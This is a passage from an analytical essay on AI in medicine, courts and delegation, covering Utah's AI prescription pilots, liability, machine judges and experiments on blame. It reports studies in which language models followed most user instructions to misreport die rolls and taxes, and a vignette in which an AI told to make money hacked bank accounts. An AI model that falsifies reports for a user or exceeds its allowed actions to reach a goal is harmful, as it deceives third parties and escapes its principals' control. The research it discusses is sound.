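Utah has expanded its programme anyway, announcing three more pilots in October 2026. One lets an app from Nolla Health issue first-time prescriptions for acne. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can move to a phase with less oversight only if its prescriptions agree with the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95 per cent of the time and the app identifies every patient who should not have the drug. The second condition matters more, because the disagreements allowed by the first could include a few dangerous mistakes among many harmless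 differences. Acne creams are also a sensible place to start, since their usual side effects are redness, dryness or peeling.

### Who is liable for a bad renewal

Suppose Hale tells Doctronic's system that her lips swelled last week. This can be a sign of a dangerous reaction to lisinopril, but the system attributes the swelling to something she ate and renews the prescription. Two days later her throat swells and she needs emergency treatment.

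In an ordinary malpractice claim, a patient has to show that a doctor owed her care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor, and injured her as a result. Hale could easily show that a competent doctor would have stopped the drug. She could also sue Doctronic, because the Utah agreement makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system and leaves patients' legal remedies intact. The company has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review).

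One precedent is a system the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs without a doctor interpreting them. Its maker accepted liability for the system's errors and took out malpractice insurance. A company that wants doctors to use a machine they cannot check has a good commercial reason to accept liability.

The state's licensing division has agreed not to discipline a clinician who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. Nolla's prescriptions will also carry a clinician's name even though no person writes them, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). This is almost the opposite of Elish's moral crumple zone, since the licensing authorities will not blame these clinicians for decisions made in their names.

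It is fair not to punish someone who decided nothing. But Hale may see a doctor's name on the label and reasonably assume the doctor has looked at her case. The agreement reduces this risk by requiring Doctronic to tell patients they are dealing with AI and to tell pharmacists which renewals came from AI. The relief covers only discipline by the state. Holland & Knight point out that the three newer agreements do not protect companies or clinicians from lawsuits or change the professional standard of care.

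Liability would be a harder question if the system had asked everything a competent doctor would ask and then misread an ambiguous answer. A careful doctor can make the same mistake without being negligent, so if the law holds the machine to the doctor's standard, Hale might get nothing.

Product liability offers another route, because it depends on whether a product was defective, not on whether anyone was careless. A new EU directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It lets a court presume a defect if the case is so technical that proving one would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. American courts have been less consistent about whether software is a product.

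### Explaining, caring and answering for mistakes

Money from an insurer replaces only part of what a patient expects from a doctor. She also expects the doctor to explain her options so that she can choose between them. The British case of Nadine Montgomery, who was small and had diabetes, shows why this is separate from medical accuracy. Her obstetrician knew of a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth but did not mention it. They did get stuck, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant.

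A machine can list risks, perhaps at greater length than a tired doctor would. But Utah's patients mainly consent to having AI handle the renewal, which is different from understanding their treatment. A doctor who heard about Hale's cough could tell her about a similar drug that seldom causes one. Doctronic's system isn't allowed to change her treatment. This restriction makes it safer, but it also means the system can't do this part of the job and would have to pass her to a physician.

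Doctors also notice things that patients have not asked about. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash while renewing a prescription. The clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. With a program, the patient has to do some of this work herself, because she must realise that the rash is worth mentioning and describe it accurately.

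However, Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. A system that asks about side effects every time may notice more than a doctor who asks nothing. Critics who compare the system with an attentive doctor are assuming a standard of care that many patients don't get.

Chatbots can sound caring, too. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) asked health professionals to compare replies from a chatbot and doctors to 195 questions on a public internet forum. They rated 45 per cent of the chatbot's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of the doctors'. The doctors were answering strangers, often briefly. The study is good evidence that software can write kind replies, but caring for a patient also includes remembering that she was frightened last year and calling her when a test result is late.

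After an error, Hale might want to know what happened and to receive an apology. Doctronic says it logs every decision point, so it may be able to reconstruct the mistake better than a doctor with poor notes. It would still need to send someone to talk to her. On Kiener's view of answerability, the people who designed the system's questions would owe her an answer even if they had been careful.

### When the doctor and the AI disagree

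A doctor can also keep her role and use AI as a second opinion. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement" for this. If the AI agrees with the doctor's diagnosis, she can go ahead. If it disagrees, she asks another doctor.

This uses scarce specialists where they are most likely to be needed, and it leaves doctors responsible for the diagnosis. It also protects the doctor who thinks the AI is wrong. In a related article with Jan-Christoph Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel warn that such a doctor may find that the burden of proof has shifted to her. If she overrules the machine alone and is wrong, she will have to justify her decision, so she may defer to the machine even when she has good reasons to disagree. A colleague can listen to those reasons and challenge them.

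The rule works well only if the doctor decides before seeing the AI's answer. Suppose a dermatologist judges whether each of 1,000 moles is cancerous and gets 100 wrong, while the AI gets 80 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong about 8 moles and disagree about 164, which a second dermatologist will examine. But if the first dermatologist sees the AI's answer before deciding, she may follow it in half of the 72 cases where she would have been right and it is wrong. They will then agree on 44 wrong answers instead of 8, and the second dermatologist won't examine those moles.

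The doctor and the machine may get the same cases wrong even if the doctor decides first, because some moles are hard for everyone to diagnose. Kempt and Nagel's rule can't catch these shared mistakes, though a routine second opinion from another doctor might also miss them.

### Time for patients, or more patients

Supporters of medical AI often hope that it will give doctors more time to care for patients. Gommers, quoted by AJMC (2026), suggests that AI could let radiologists focus on other clinical tasks and might shorten waiting times. The cardiologist Eric Topol goes further in his book *Deep Medicine*, arguing that machines could take over routine work and let doctors return to listening to their patients.

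Robert Sparrow, whose argument about autonomous weapons appeared earlier, and Joshua Hatherley doubt that this will happen. In *High Hopes for "Deep Medicine"?* (2020), they argue that economic pressures will largely determine how the saved time is used. If software saves a doctor ten minutes per appointment, her employer can let her talk to each patient for longer, or it can book more patients. Many employers will prefer the second option, and Sparrow and Hatherley expect relationships between doctors and patients to get worse.

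This prediction about institutions may apply more to a profit-making American hospital than to Swedish public screening, but it is still a strong objection to the idea that better technology will produce more care by itself. A health service that wants longer appointments has to pay for them, whether or not it uses AI.

But seeing more patients is also a way of caring for people, particularly those who would otherwise see no doctor. According to Doctronic's proposal, 24 of Utah's 29 counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and some have none at all. If Hale lives in one of these places and would have to wait three weeks for an appointment, her main alternative to the machine is going three weeks without her pills. She could reasonably choose the machine even if she would rather see a doctor and thinks the doctor would be slightly safer. Stanford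 FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, also takes the shortages seriously and regards the pilot's safeguards as meaningful.

The reply is weaker when patients have other options. Doctronic itself has more than 100 physicians in Utah and offers video appointments with a physician for $39, while an AI renewal costs $4. Patients who can afford the appointment could get a renewal without the AI, though the AI is cheaper and quicker. For those who can't, the state could pay the $35 difference, and it might save more than it spends if continuous treatment keeps people out of hospital.

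Patients can make this choice sensibly only if they know how the options compare. Utah could compare them by randomly assigning volunteers to an AI renewal, a video appointment or the usual process, then counting their days without medicine, side effects and hospital admissions. Before starting, it would have to decide how many extra side effects it would accept for fewer days without medicine, and patients should have a say in that.

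## The machine judge: whether equal verdicts make an equal judge

Doctors can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, but judges can seldom check their rulings this way. In 1921 New York's highest court decided a dispute over a country house. The builder had mistakenly installed a different brand of pipe from the one in the contract. The pipes were just as good, and replacing them would have meant tearing open finished walls, but the owner refused to pay the remaining $3,483.46. The court found for the builder by four votes to three, and no later event could show which side was right.

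Anyone who claims that a machine judges as well as a person therefore needs another standard. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, suggested using the written opinions in which judges justify their decisions.

### Volokh's blind test

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) proposes evaluating a machine judge with a Modified John Henry Test, named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten human judges write opinions on the same ten cases. A panel, perhaps of retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who or what wrote each one. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average human judge's, Volokh would accept the program as a judge. The program has to match only the people it would replace, so a machine for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appeal judges.

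Volokh uses "persuade" to mean that the panel agrees with the result, not merely that it admires the argument. He prefers this test to asking which opinion is correct, because lawyers disagree about that. The program could write the best opinion it can for each possible result, estimate how persuasive each would be, and choose the most persuasive. In the pipe case, it would draft one opinion for the builder and one for the owner, and issue whichever scored better.

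Findings of fact need a different test. Volokh would show the contestants recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know who was lying, perhaps from evidence withheld from the contestants.

A panel of experts is hard to fool, but a program that searches for the most persuasive argument may also find the mistakes that experts are least likely to notice. Volokh replies that we choose human judges by the same fallible means. That is true, but the program can write an opinion for every possible result before choosing one, which few human judges do.

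The test is also poor at finding rare errors. A program that makes a disastrous mistake in one case in 200 has about a 95 per cent chance of getting through ten cases without one. Someone would have to set a margin and test enough cases, as in a non-inferiority trial. If one program replaced a thousand judges, it might repeat a mistake in every similar case. Volokh suggests having several separately designed programs vote on questions of fact.

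A written opinion is only part of a judge's work. The panel does not see whether the judge let a nervous witness finish her answer, or noticed that a man without a lawyer had misunderstood the question. Volokh himself says that AI judges would need protection against hacking, and that using them in most American courts would require a constitutional amendment.

Nobody seems to have run the full test. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford experiment that comes close. Sixteen American law professors rated answers to questions about contract law without knowing who had written them, and they preferred the AI's answers to their colleagues'. But these were short answers for students, with no legal consequences for anyone.

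### Precedent and sympathy

Another way to compare judges with machines is to change one feature of a case and see whether the verdict changes. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, did this with American federal judges, who had 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The four versions of the case differed in whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was sympathetic.

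The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the decision, but the rate at which they upheld it differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. It responded strongly to the precedent but not to sympathy, as law students had in the same experiment. They tried to prompt the model to behave more like the judges but failed.

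The contrast is striking, but Spamann and Klöhn had only 32 judges, about eight for each version, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. They also describe the precedent as weak, so a judge who declined to follow it had not necessarily made a mistake. Running GPT-4o many times is more like asking one judge the same question repeatedly than asking many judges.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence about the machine than about the judges. In *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case in which they had to work out which state's law applied. Some judges had to apply a fixed rule and others a more flexible standard. The researchers found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and this time no evidence that sympathy did. In an earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann report that many judges awarded full compensation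 even where the law seemed to cap it.

Posner and Saran later put this case to a newer model, GPT-5. Posner described the results in an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. GPT-5 applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes, whereas the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The models followed the law closely in both experiments, but the results conflict on whether sympathy moves human judges.

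Models also seem to sentence more consistently than human judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional crimes, and found that the models' sentences varied significantly less. This is an advantage for defendants, whose sentences should not depend on which courtroom they are sent to. But consistent sentences can still be unjust, as they would be if a machine gave every defendant ten years.

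### What following the law is worth

Posner and Saran say that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did, and ask whether this made it a better or worse judge. The result shows either that the judges were fallible or that they were wiser than the model, according to a newspaper column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

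The answer depends on what judges are for. If their main task is to make rulings predictable, the models did better. Kieffaber (2025) argues that anyone who values predictability above all must welcome an AI judge. The three dissenters in the pipe case reasoned similarly that the owner had specified a brand and was entitled to get it. But if judges should also stop a rule from producing results that hardly anyone would want, strict consistency can be a defect. The majority thought it too harsh for the builder to lose the last payment over a trivial and innocent mistake.

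In his lecture, Posner pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges. This is a weaker objection to the machine than it seems, because people would object to student judges for many other reasons, such as their inexperience with dishonest witnesses. A machine that applies the law as rigidly as students do need not share their other faults.

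The human judges' departures from the law are also hard to defend as wisdom. A defendant's likeable character may be a reason for a shorter sentence, but it is irrelevant to whether a lower court applied the law correctly. Full compensation for an injured person is easier to defend, but a wise exception should apply to everyone in the same position, and judges who had read the same file disagreed. Either some of them were wrong, or the law was so unclear that neither answer was a mistake.

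A machine that followed precedent would probably find for the builder today, because the 1921 decision is itself a precedent. Whether it would have done so in 1921 is much less clear. Strict machines can preserve the exceptions that earlier judges made, but someone still has to make new ones. A tribunal that hears thousands of parking cases rarely needs new exceptions. Its rules are settled, as in Luhmann's pension office, and it may not matter who or what applies them. A supreme court exists largely for cases that existing law does not settle, so it has to decide what the rules are.

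### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons would be objectionable even if they always chose the right targets, because a machine cannot act for moral reasons. They imagined a racist who joins a just war because he longs to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys all the laws of war, but there is still something wrong with what he does.

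The argument may be even stronger for courts. If a judge convicts a guilty man because she hates his ethnic group, and an appeal court finds out, it will normally order a new trial, however strong the evidence was. The law requires more than a correct verdict. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) makes a related objection in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. Even if a machine could accurately predict a good judge's decisions, it would do so from correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts.

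Volokh replies that human judges often don't know why they reached a decision either, and merely offer explanations they hope will persuade. The war crimes experiment supports him. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, which had no detectable effect on their decisions, but never mentioned the defendants' characters, even though these affected the outcome. Posner likewise complains that an AI's stated reasons may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

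However, this shows only that people often fall short of the standard. A judge who is unaware of her own bias has failed to do something she could have done, whereas Purves and his colleagues deny that a machine could ever do it.

A better reply is that the hateful judge is objectionable because she responds to something that should not count. Researchers can check whether a machine does the same by changing details of a case. The verdict should stay the same if they change the defendant's ethnicity, but not if they make the builder's pipes leak. Volokh recommends such tests for prejudice, and notes that they are much harder to run on people, who remember the first version of the case. Researchers could also rewrite a party's argument in plain English. If the machine then ruled against him, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's worry about syntax would be justified.

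A machine that passed many such tests would respond to the right considerations without caring about any of them. That seems enough for deciding who owes $3,483.46. It is less clear that it is enough for a murder conviction, which also condemns the defendant on behalf of the community, because a machine cannot condemn anyone if it does not disapprove of anything.

### What a thumbs-up means

In 2023 a Canadian judge had to decide whether a farmer had agreed to sell flax when he answered a photo of a contract with a thumbs-up emoji. The farmer said he meant only that he had received the contract. The judge held that he had accepted it, partly because he had agreed to earlier contracts with equally short replies such as "yup".

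The sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch would call sending that emoji a polimorphic action. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), they distinguish mimeomorphic actions, such as a golf swing, which people can perform by repeating the same behaviour, from polimorphic actions, whose proper form depends on the social situation. Greeting people is polimorphic, because a colleague who says "good morning" the same way each time he passes would soon seem to be rude or joking. On their view, a machine can reproduce a golf swing by copying the movements, but it cannot greet people properly without understanding the society they live in.

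Judges often have to answer questions that call for such understanding, like whether a driver took reasonable care or a landlord gave proper notice. Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, two Canadian legal scholars, similarly argue that an AI cannot truly follow legal rules because it has had no childhood and shares no way of life with the people it would judge. Volokh answers that the AI's opinions only have to persuade people who do share a way of life.

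Language models also weaken the objection in a way Collins and Kusch could hardly have foreseen in 1998. Their answers vary with the context instead of repeating a fixed behaviour, and they are trained on an enormous amount of what people have written to one another. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeal judge, asked two chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Ai judges arbitration*, a feature from The Verge, reports that ChatGPT said yes, while Google's chatbot set out the criteria for applying the term. Newsom thought judges could use such answers as one piece of evidence about the ordinary meaning of words, though he warned that models do not capture how people speak offline.

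The objection is more convincing when customs are changing. Volokh would replace AI judges every few years, which might keep up with gradual changes in meaning. But the first judge to rule on a thumbs-up can't simply report what everyone understands by it. His ruling partly settles what it will mean, and farmers who hear about it will reply to contracts more carefully. Even if a machine could rule as sensibly, people might deny that it had the right to settle the matter for them.

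### Who speaks for the court

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) observes that any human or computer can put words on a page, but argues that making them a legitimate act of legal interpretation takes "something more". A verdict gives someone a debt or a criminal record, so that "something more" may be an author with the authority to impose either. Paar (2026) argues that making room for AI judges would mean radically rethinking the judiciary's role in democratic societies.

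Whether a judge belongs to the community probably affects how willingly people accept her court more than whether it can decide cases. Some people would say she must belong, since a judge normally has to live under the laws she applies. But several Caribbean countries still send their final appeals to the Privy Council in London, where most of the judges are British, and its rulings are binding. Many people in the region object to this, and some countries have moved their appeals to a Caribbean court.

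Accountability is harder to do without. A human judge gives reasons in her own name, and a legislature can usually remove her for serious misconduct. A law could make the head of a court answer for a machine's verdicts, much as Australian laws attribute a computer's output to an official. This would work better in one respect, because a program is easier to replace than a judge with life tenure.

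But that could easily threaten independence. If a government could replace the program after losing a case, people suing the government would have little protection. Volokh proposes that the people who choose the programs be appointed to staggered eighteen-year terms. This would help, but those people would then hold much of the power that judges hold now, and their accountability would matter just as much.

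Posner thinks people will want a human judge even for a case so close that either result would be reasonable. In his lecture, he asked for "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A person, unlike a coin, can respond to criticism. But the losing party may care more about being able to appeal than about having someone to argue with, and a legal system could let them appeal a machine's verdict to a human.

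### Advice to a sentencing judge

Courts have mostly avoided the problem of authorship by keeping a human judge. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines "simulated judgments", which a language model helps to write while a judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. Judges were using computer-generated advice well before language models could draft an opinion.

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included high risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the risk assessment when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its method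 secret and partly because the scores described groups of offenders and not him personally.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It allowed judges to consider risk scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge who considers a score must explain which other factors support the sentence. Reports that include scores must also carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned whether the scores treat minority offenders fairly.

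The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but he had no reliable way of knowing. The judges in the war crimes experiment gave reasons that did not match what had influenced them. In the SCHUFA case, the European court asked how lenders generally behaved when a score was low, which is better evidence of a score's influence than one decision-maker's own account. Wisconsin could have looked for such evidence by comparing sentences in otherwise similar cases with and without a score.

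### The arbitrator's draft

Arbitration allows machines a larger role than courts do, because the parties can agree to use a private decision-maker. Volokh suggested that AI judges should start in arbitration. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) argues that automated arbitration would be predictable, efficient and very cheap.

The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that can be settled from documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can correct the summary. It then drafts a decision with reasons, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and signs.

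The dispute over the pipes might suit this system well if it arose today. The builder would notice if the summary left out that the walls were already finished, and he would have good reason to say so. A bank employee who reviews a credit score usually gets no such help from the applicant. The parties' consent also partly answers the objection about authority, though consent would mean much less if a company put AI arbitration in the small print of a phone contract.

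The human arbitrator's review matters especially here because an error she misses will probably stand. American courts rarely overturn an arbitration award merely because the arbitrator misread the contract. The association could test its arbitrators with drafts that contain deliberate mistakes, much as a bank could test its reviewers. If the arbitrators signed most of these drafts, the parties would know that the review they were paying for caught few errors.

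## Experiments on delegation: how people act and whom they blame

Some ways of telling a machine how to do a task leave more unsaid than others. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects how honest people are. They asked Americans to report ten die rolls and paid one cent for each reported 1, two cents for each 2, and so on up to six cents. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

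In the first study, the researchers divided 597 people at random into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple program do it, and each group instructed the program differently:

- Some wrote explicit rules, stating which number to report for each of the six possible rolls.
- Some chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. The reports were accurate in one set, sometimes too high in another, and always six in the third.
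- Some set a goal on a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| Who or what reported the rolls | Honest participants | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% | 90 to 98% |
| A program following explicit rules | about 75% | 67 to 81% |
| A program trained on examples | about 50% | 43 to 60% |
| A program given a goal | about 15% | 8 to 19% |

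In a second study, with 801 people, delegating was optional. About half of those who had the option used it, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

The last two rows of the table are hard to compare with the others. Participants with a dial counted as honest only if they chose the position at the accurate end, so someone who set it at random had a one-in-seven chance (about 14 per cent) of counting as honest. With the example sets, the chance was one in three. Most people probably did not choose at random, and changing the dial's labels made little difference. But part of the fall from 95 to 15 per cent may come from the number of dishonest options the researchers offered.

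### A lie that nobody has to state

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that lying is morally uncomfortable because most people want to see themselves, and be seen, as honest. A participant who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has stated the lie, while one who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she only asked for a good result, without deciding which rolls the program will falsify. People can also avoid stating the lie when they give instructions in words. Scientific American quotes a participant in one of the die-roll experiments who asked for the right thing to be done, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

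The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions but found no clear pattern in the answers. Vagueness also can't explain why honesty fell to 75 per cent among people who wrote explicit rules, a result the researchers had not expected. Perhaps delegating the report is enough to ease some people's consciences, or a few participants filled in an unfamiliar form carelessly.

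The design also does not show what people would do at work. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, they had no colleagues to disappoint, and they may have thought that researchers who offered them a "maximize profit" setting didn't mind if they used it.

A vague instruction need not make anyone less responsible, even if it feels more innocent. When the researchers asked a separate group what a program would do after learning from each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. People who chose the all-sixes set could therefore foresee the result, and they controlled whether to use that set. Their position was much like that of the driver who knew he had epilepsy, except that they stood to gain from what went wrong.

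Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports this effect in a game where a group suffers a loss if its members contribute too little. Perhaps people who choose a strategy in advance are less tempted to withhold contributions later. The effect of delegating probably depends on what the task rewards and on what people can ask the agent to do.

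### An assistant who can refuse

People also delegate to other people, who may refuse to cheat. In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from humans.

The researchers gave the instructions to language models and to 975 people, who could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 per cent. About half of the people refused, although refusing cost them money.

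A fourth study used a tax declaration instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. This time they asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from people. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a person to declare 85.0 per cent. Models complied with about 60 per cent of requests to declare nothing. Across the two studies, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the fully dishonest requests.

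The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective way the researchers found to make these models more honest was to end the user's request with a sentence forbidding misreporting under any circumstances. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked much less well in the die-roll task, where only GPT-4 usually followed it. A user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add such a prohibition, and a company would have to write a separate one for every kind of lie.

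Clerks can refuse improper orders, which gives an office a safeguard that nobody has to design. A manager who wants a pension file falsified has to find a clerk who will do it, and the clerk may tell someone. If she replaces the clerk with an obedient program, more files may be falsified even if she makes no more requests than before. The program's compliance doesn't reduce her responsibility, and she no longer has a clerk who might share the blame.

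### Blaming the AI for a vague request

People may blame an automated system more than the person who delegated a task to it. In an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated the AI as more blameworthy than the user, more of a cause of the losses, and better able to foresee them.

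If people generally react this way, a vague instruction may protect someone's reputation as well as her conscience. But all the participants read the same story, so the experiment does not show how much more they would have blamed a user who had asked for the hacking. The user in the story also had a harmless goal. She may deserve little blame if she could not have expected a crime, but that doesn't mean the AI deserves the rest.

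How human an AI seems may also affect whom people blame. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* describes a small experiment in which about 100 people judged a case of wrongdoing involving AI. The researchers led some of them to see more of a mind in the AI, and this group held the AI more responsible (*d* = 0.35) and the company less responsible (*d* = −0.34). *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and values around a third are fairly small. The researchers used one-sided tests, and neither result would have passed the stricter two-sided test. If the effect is real, a company may avoid some blame by giving its chatbot a name and a personality.

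Blaming an AI can also reduce the compensation a victim receives. Suppose jurors award a woman $100,000 and assign 40 per cent of the fault to the AI, 40 per cent to its developer and 20 per cent to the user. The AI has no money, so unless someone else pays its share, she receives only $60,000. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault before and after researchers remove the AI from the list of parties they can blame. A court would need to know whether jurors then move the AI's 40 per cent to the developer, the user or the victim herself.

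### When the driver and the car both fail

People do not always blame the machine more. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an early version of a 2020 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports how people judged crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories the main driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, so both made a mistake. In others the main driver was on a safe course, and the backup steered into the pedestrian.

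When only the backup made a mistake, it hardly mattered whether the backup was a person or a machine. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. In the second study, with 382 participants in these cases, the regression results imply the following ratings on a 100-point scale:

| Main driver | Backup | Rating of the person | Rating of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Machine | about 73 | about 49 |
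| Machine | Person | about 70 | about 60 |
| Machine | None | not applicable | about 76 |

The first study, with 786 participants, also included a car with two machine drivers. The machine acting as main driver was rated 68.0 when its backup was another machine and 57.2 when its backup was a person, although it made the same mistake in both cases. Participants considered people and machines equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the difference. In a third study, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and the difference between people and machines disappeared.

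Some of the drop in the first study may be reasonable. The researchers averaged the ratings of the car and its manufacturer, and both mistakes trace back to the manufacturer when both drivers are machines, but only one does when the backup is human. This can't explain why the person received so much more blame than the machine when each made one mistake. The ratings also combined blame with causal responsibility, so they don't measure moral blame alone.

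Iyad Rahwan, who worked on both the car and the die-roll experiments, argues in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that if the public and perhaps the courts tend to excuse the technology, governments may need to regulate the cars' safety directly instead of relying on lawsuits. The results also suggest that ordinary observers can help create a moral crumple zone without encouragement from a company. The Florida jury was not lenient towards Tesla, but unlike most participants in experiments, it had heard weeks of evidence and argument about the company's choices.

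Later experiments suggest that people are not generally lenient towards machines. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers across different situations. Participants also blamed drivers more for mistakes in simple situations than in new or complex ones. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, participants blamed autonomous vehicles more than human drivers in five of six otherwise identical accidents, but the pattern sharply reversed in the sixth.

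These studies mostly compare a machine with a person driving a different car, whereas Awad and colleagues' main result concerns a person and a machine who share a car and both make mistakes. People may judge a machine harshly when it drives alone but still blame the human more when there is one in the car. That would fit most of the findings, though it doesn't explain why Awad and colleagues found no difference when only one of the two drivers made a mistake.

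### Less outrage at a biased program

People's reactions to discrimination seem to depend partly on motives. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues asked people about companies whose hiring disadvantaged women. They ran eight experiments with more than 3,900 participants in Canada, Norway and the United States, according to *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. People were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a person had.

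The researchers attribute the effect to people's belief that machines lack the motivation to be prejudiced. It appeared even among Norwegian tech workers who said they knew a lot about AI. Participants were more outraged, however, if male programmers at a company known for sexism had created the algorithm. Bigman and colleagues also found that companies got less praise when an algorithm, rather than an employee, reduced gender inequality. People were also less likely to find a company legally liable for discrimination if an algorithm had caused it.

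The explanation about motives is less certain than the difference in outrage. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster based on four studies with 1,252 participants, reported that people saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so a misunderstanding between rival groups is unlikely to explain the conflicting results. The wording of the stories or the kind of decision may matter.

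A manager who rejects a woman because he despises women insults her as well as denying her the job. A program that rejects her because of a pattern it picked up from old hiring files does not despise her, so it is reasonable to be less angry at the program than at him. But she has lost the same job in both cases, and the company chose the program and could have tested it. Discrimination law often applies to unintentional discrimination for this reason. The program's lack of malice does not excuse the company, because the question is who should have prevented the loss.

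### Sharing responsibility with the machine

Hyungrae Noh, a philosopher at Pusan National University, argues that the AI itself should share responsibility. According to EEJournal, he accepts that AI lacks consciousness and free will, and he proposes notions of responsibility for unintended and unforeseen harm. These involve correcting the fault and preventing it from happening again, and they apply to programmers and users as well as to the system. Under this approach, if a hiring program began rejecting women, its developers would have a duty to change or remove it even if they had done nothing wrong.

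For the people involved, this is close to Kiener's view that someone can owe an answer for a harm without being at fault. Assigning a share of responsibility to the AI itself is harder to defend. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that responsibility "cannot be distributed to a component that structurally cannot bear it", and that using AI concentrates responsibility on designers, deployers and operators. Noh could reply that he is distributing the work of correction, not blame. But when engineers retrain the hiring program, they do the correcting, so the program has not carried out a duty.

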